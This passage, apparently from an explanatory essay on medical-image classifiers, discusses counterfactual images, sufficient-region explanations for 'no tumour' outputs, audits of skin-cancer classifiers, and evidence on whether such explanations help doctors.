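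In the second experiment, five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real and 20 generated photographs showed disease that needed a referral. They agreed with the intended label for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones. The selection favoured the generated photographs, since more than half of the participants in the first experiment had mistaken each one for real. Even so, the result suggests that the added lesions look like real disease to a doctor.

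It is less clear which classifier's criteria for disease the counterfactual images reflect. When Ilanchezian and colleagues used only the ordinary classifier to guide the generator, the lesions it added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. To get visible lesions, they added a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples. Its balanced accuracy was 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary one, so they used its gradients only to the extent that these roughly agreed with the ordinary classifier's.

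The lesions in the final pictures therefore come partly from the second classifier and the diffusion model. This is fine for the paper's intended uses, such as training doctors and educating patients, but it makes the pictures weaker explanations of the ordinary classifier, which may have been responding to something much fainter.

The method uses a penalty to keep each generated picture close to the original. When this penalty was set high, the method could still add enough lesions to turn a healthy eye into a diseased one, but it could not remove all the lesions from a diseased eye. Overdetermination would produce this pattern. If any one lesion is enough for the classifier to label an eye "diseased", changing the label of an eye with ten lesions requires removing all ten, while changing the label of a healthy eye requires adding only one. The generator may also be partly responsible, because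 it sometimes smoothed the picture or left traces when it removed lesions.

### An audit of skin-lesion classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used counterfactual images to find out what five skin-cancer classifiers rely on in general. (The study appeared in a journal in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.) Two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps and the others from academic work or a competition. The audit went like this:

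1. For each classifier, train one generator on close-up images taken through a dermatoscope and another on ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator makes two versions of a picture, one that the classifier considers benign and one that it considers malignant.
2. Discard any pair that falls on the wrong side of the classifier's threshold or contains visible artefacts.
3. Show the remaining pairs to two dermatologists separately, in random order and without revealing the classifier's answers.
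4. Ask them which version looks more like melanoma and what differs between the two.
5. Count how often each difference appears across thousands of images.

Comparing two generated versions with each other is safer than comparing one with the original, because any change the generator makes to every picture appears in both. DeGrave and colleagues also altered Singla's method so that the generator learns to change only what affects the classifier's output.

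A darker lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, which usually associated it with malignancy, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm, which rated darker lesions as more benign in dermatoscope images, a type it had never been trained on.

Other differences were unrelated to the lesion. Hair on the surrounding skin usually shifted the classifiers' predictions for dermatoscope images toward benign. Darker surrounding skin shifted predictions for clinical photographs toward malignant, most noticeably in the one classifier known to have been trained only on images of light skin. Pinker surrounding skin shifted one classifier's predictions toward benign and another's toward malignant.

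The pinkness often covered the whole picture, which suggested that the classifiers were responding to the lighting or the camera's colour balance. DeGrave and colleagues checked this without a generator, by shifting the colours of 20,260 images and running the classifiers again. The outputs moved in the directions expected from the audit, and the largest average change was a fall of 0.17.

This is some of the best evidence that counterfactual images can reveal what a classifier uses, because a separate experiment confirmed the finding. But the experiment covered only one of the findings. There was no reliable way to add or remove most of the other features, such as an irregular pattern of pigment, without changing something else. The counts also don't measure how strongly a feature affects the output, since they depend on how common the feature is and how easily a dermatologist can see it.

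A saliency map would probably have missed the colour effect, because a tint covers the whole picture and leaves no particular place to highlight. Replacing one segment at a time wouldn't reveal it either, because the rest of the picture keeps its tint. As with the two patches of fluid, such a test might detect the tint only if it replaced many segments together, but black or grey replacements would then remove everything else in those segments too.

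### Why is there no tumour?

We can usually point to some region in a scan classified as "tumour", but not in one classified as "no tumour". *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) reports that in ultrasound scans where the model found no nodule, the saliency maps were brightest around the border of the image, and interprets this as a sign that the model was not focusing on anything inside. That may be true, but some part of a map has to be the brightest, and these maps don't explain why the model found no nodule.

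The usual two tests don't help explain a "no tumour" output. Suppose a brain scan has ten sites where a tumour could be, and a classifier outputs "tumour" if at least one of them looks like a tumour. In a healthy scan, covering sites with black doesn't change the output (if black doesn't itself look like a tumour), so there are no counterfactual sets. A completely black picture also gives "no tumour", so the smallest sufficient region is empty.

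If the replacement value is tumour tissue, however, changing any one site changes the result, so each site is a counterfactual set by itself, and the only sufficient region contains all ten. The clear sites are joint causes of "no tumour", just as several tumours would overdetermine "tumour". Explaining an absence therefore depends on replacing healthy tissue with something from the foil class.

Chockler and Halpern argue that Halpern's definition of explanation already covers such cases, but rare diseases cause a complication. Their version for uncertain situations grades an explanation by two probabilities:

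- α is the probability that at least part of the explanation belongs to an actual cause of the result, among images that have both the explanation and the result.
- β is the probability that setting the chosen pixels to their present values produces the result, among all the images under consideration.

Because very few people have a brain tumour, almost any pixel scores well on both α and β. The classifier outputs "no tumour" for most images whatever that pixel's value is, so β is high. Changing the pixel together with enough of its neighbours would usually change the output to "tumour", so α is high too. But one healthy pixel is a poor reason to believe that there is no tumour anywhere.

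Chockler and Halpern suggest considering only patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring both probabilities to be very close to 1. Some invented figures for β illustrate why this helps, assuming a perfect classifier, ten equally likely tumour sites and at most one tumour per patient.

| Sites that the explanation fixes as clear | β if 1% of patients have a tumour | β if 40% have one |
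|---|---|---|
| One | 0.991 | 0.64 |
| Five | 0.995 | 0.80 |
| Nine | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| Ten | 1 | 1 |

If we require a β of at least 0.95, an explanation has to cover only one site in the general population, but among the suspected cases it has to cover nine, which is nearly everywhere that a tumour might be.

A radiologist wouldn't give a long list of clear sites. Chockler and Halpern imagine an expert who points to the most suspicious parts of the brain and explains why each is not a tumour. Their definition can produce a similar explanation if we lower the required β, or if we consider only images in which the unsuspicious areas are blank.

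They also propose a shortcut that uses medical knowledge. If no tumour is smaller than a certain size, a grid of healthy pixels with gaps smaller than that size rules out a tumour. For example, if every tumour fills at least a 10 by 10 block, every eighth pixel in each direction is enough. In a 200 by 200 slice, that is 625 of the 40,000 pixels.

If we could be sure that the net's pixels were healthy, the net would show that the patient has no tumour, because real tumours are too large to fit between those pixels. But the net doesn't necessarily explain the classifier's decision, because the classifier might output "tumour" for a bright speck small enough to fit between them.

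### Borrowing the evidence for a tumour

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, from September 2026, deals with negative results by making the smallest change that would turn them positive. It uses ReX, the tool that finds sufficient regions, and needs no image generator:

1. Run ReX in advance on training images that the classifier considers diseased, and store the region that explains each one.
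2. Given an image classified as healthy, find the diseased image whose pixel values are closest to it overall.
3. List the pixel values in that image's stored region.
4. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the centre of the stored region or wherever a doctor chooses.
5. Move each pixel in the rectangle a step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier. Take larger steps until the class changes.
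6. If it doesn't change, try a larger rectangle. Once it does, smooth the edges.

In one example, the classifier missed a tumour that a person had marked on the scan, and a small change to the scan was enough to change the output to "tumour". A doctor could use the method to ask how much brighter the missed area would have had to be for the classifier to detect it.

The paper tested the method on 560 slices of brain MRI and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative, rightly or wrongly. The best version used complete explanations, which are both sufficient and necessary. It changed the class for 85% of the brain slices while staying within 0.25 of the original on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference where 0 means none. For skin lesions, it changed the class for 67% while staying within 0.48.

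The two competing methods, a diffusion model and the GAN from *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022), made much larger changes than ReX's method. The GAN changed the class for most of the brain slices, but its pictures resembled each other more than the original scans did, so it had apparently learned one alteration that worked on nearly all of them. On skin lesions, both competing methods changed the class more often than ReX's did if large changes were allowed.

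Measuring closeness to the original image favours a method that edits one rectangle and stops as soon as the class changes. The edited image may also resemble an adversarial example more than a picture of a tumour. The paper accepts this, and argues that an audit should expose a classifier that outputs "tumour" after a change that is not a tumour. This is a good argument for engineers, but a doctor might be less sure what to do with a faint grey rectangle. The paper leaves tests with clinicians to future work.

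ReX can look for several separate sufficient regions, but the paper reports that no image in these two collections had more than one. By contrast, MultEX often found several in photographs of everyday objects, and CLEAR Image reported overdetermination in 17% of chest X-rays. The difference is probably due to the diseases themselves, since a photograph of a skin lesion usually shows only one lesion. Overdetermination may therefore matter much more for some diseases than for others.

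Earlier work by the same group includes *MRxaI* (2023), on explaining image classifiers in medicine, and *3D ReX* (2025), which extends ReX from two-dimensional images to three-dimensional brain scans.

### Do explanations help doctors?

An explanation could improve a doctor's diagnosis, or it could just make the doctor trust the classifier more. The early evidence on saliency maps was discouraging. Arun and colleagues mention one study in which doctors who saw the classifier's prediction with saliency maps did no better than doctors who saw only the prediction. In another, eye specialists gave high ratings to guided backpropagation, the method whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network.

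*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) compared saliency maps with animated counterfactuals made by the latent shift method. Two radiologists rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that each of 240 predictions was correct. A useful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions without raising it in false ones.

With counterfactuals, confidence rose by 0.15 points for true positives, which was statistically significant, and by 0.04 points for false positives, which was not. Confidence should rise more for true positives, but both effects are tiny and the difference between them could easily be chance. That difference is 0.11 points, with a standard error of about 0.09 estimated from the reported p-values. The radiologists were rating the classifier, not making their own diagnoses, so the study can't show whether patients would benefit.

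Some critics doubt that any explanation of this kind could reassure a doctor about an individual patient. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made the case in 2021. The argument can be put like this:

1. A saliency map shows which part of an X-ray mattered, but not what the classifier found there.
2. If the map highlights a shadow on the lung, the doctor will naturally assume that the classifier recognised the shadow as pneumonia. It may have responded to something else in the same place.
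3. If the map highlights something odd, the doctor can't tell whether the classifier or the map is wrong.
4. So the map doesn't tell the doctor whether to believe this particular diagnosis. Careful testing on many patients is a better reason to trust the classifier.

Counterfactual images can show what a classifier responds to as well as where. For example, a pair of images in which the skin turns pinker shows that the classifier responds to the colour of the skin. But an odd change in a generated image may come from the generator rather than the classifier.

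Another reply is that explanations are for auditing classifiers, not for reassuring doctors. DeGrave and colleagues used thousands of counterfactuals to form a hypothesis about colour, then tested it on thousands of real images. This seems to be the strongest use of explanations in medicine so far, but defending explanations this way means accepting the critics' conclusion about individual patients.

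The conclusion is still slightly too strong, because a direct test can give a doctor good reason to doubt a single diagnosis. If covering a hospital's text marker changes the result from "pneumonia" to "healthy", the doctor should ignore the classifier's result for that X-ray, however accurate it has been on other patients.

Reassurance is much harder to justify, partly because of overdetermination. Suppose the marker and the shadow are each enough for the classifier to output "pneumonia". A method that looks for one sufficient region may correctly return the shadow, and covering the marker would not change the output. Both results would give the doctor reason to feel reassured, but the classifier would still diagnose pneumonia in a healthy patient whose X-ray carried the marker.
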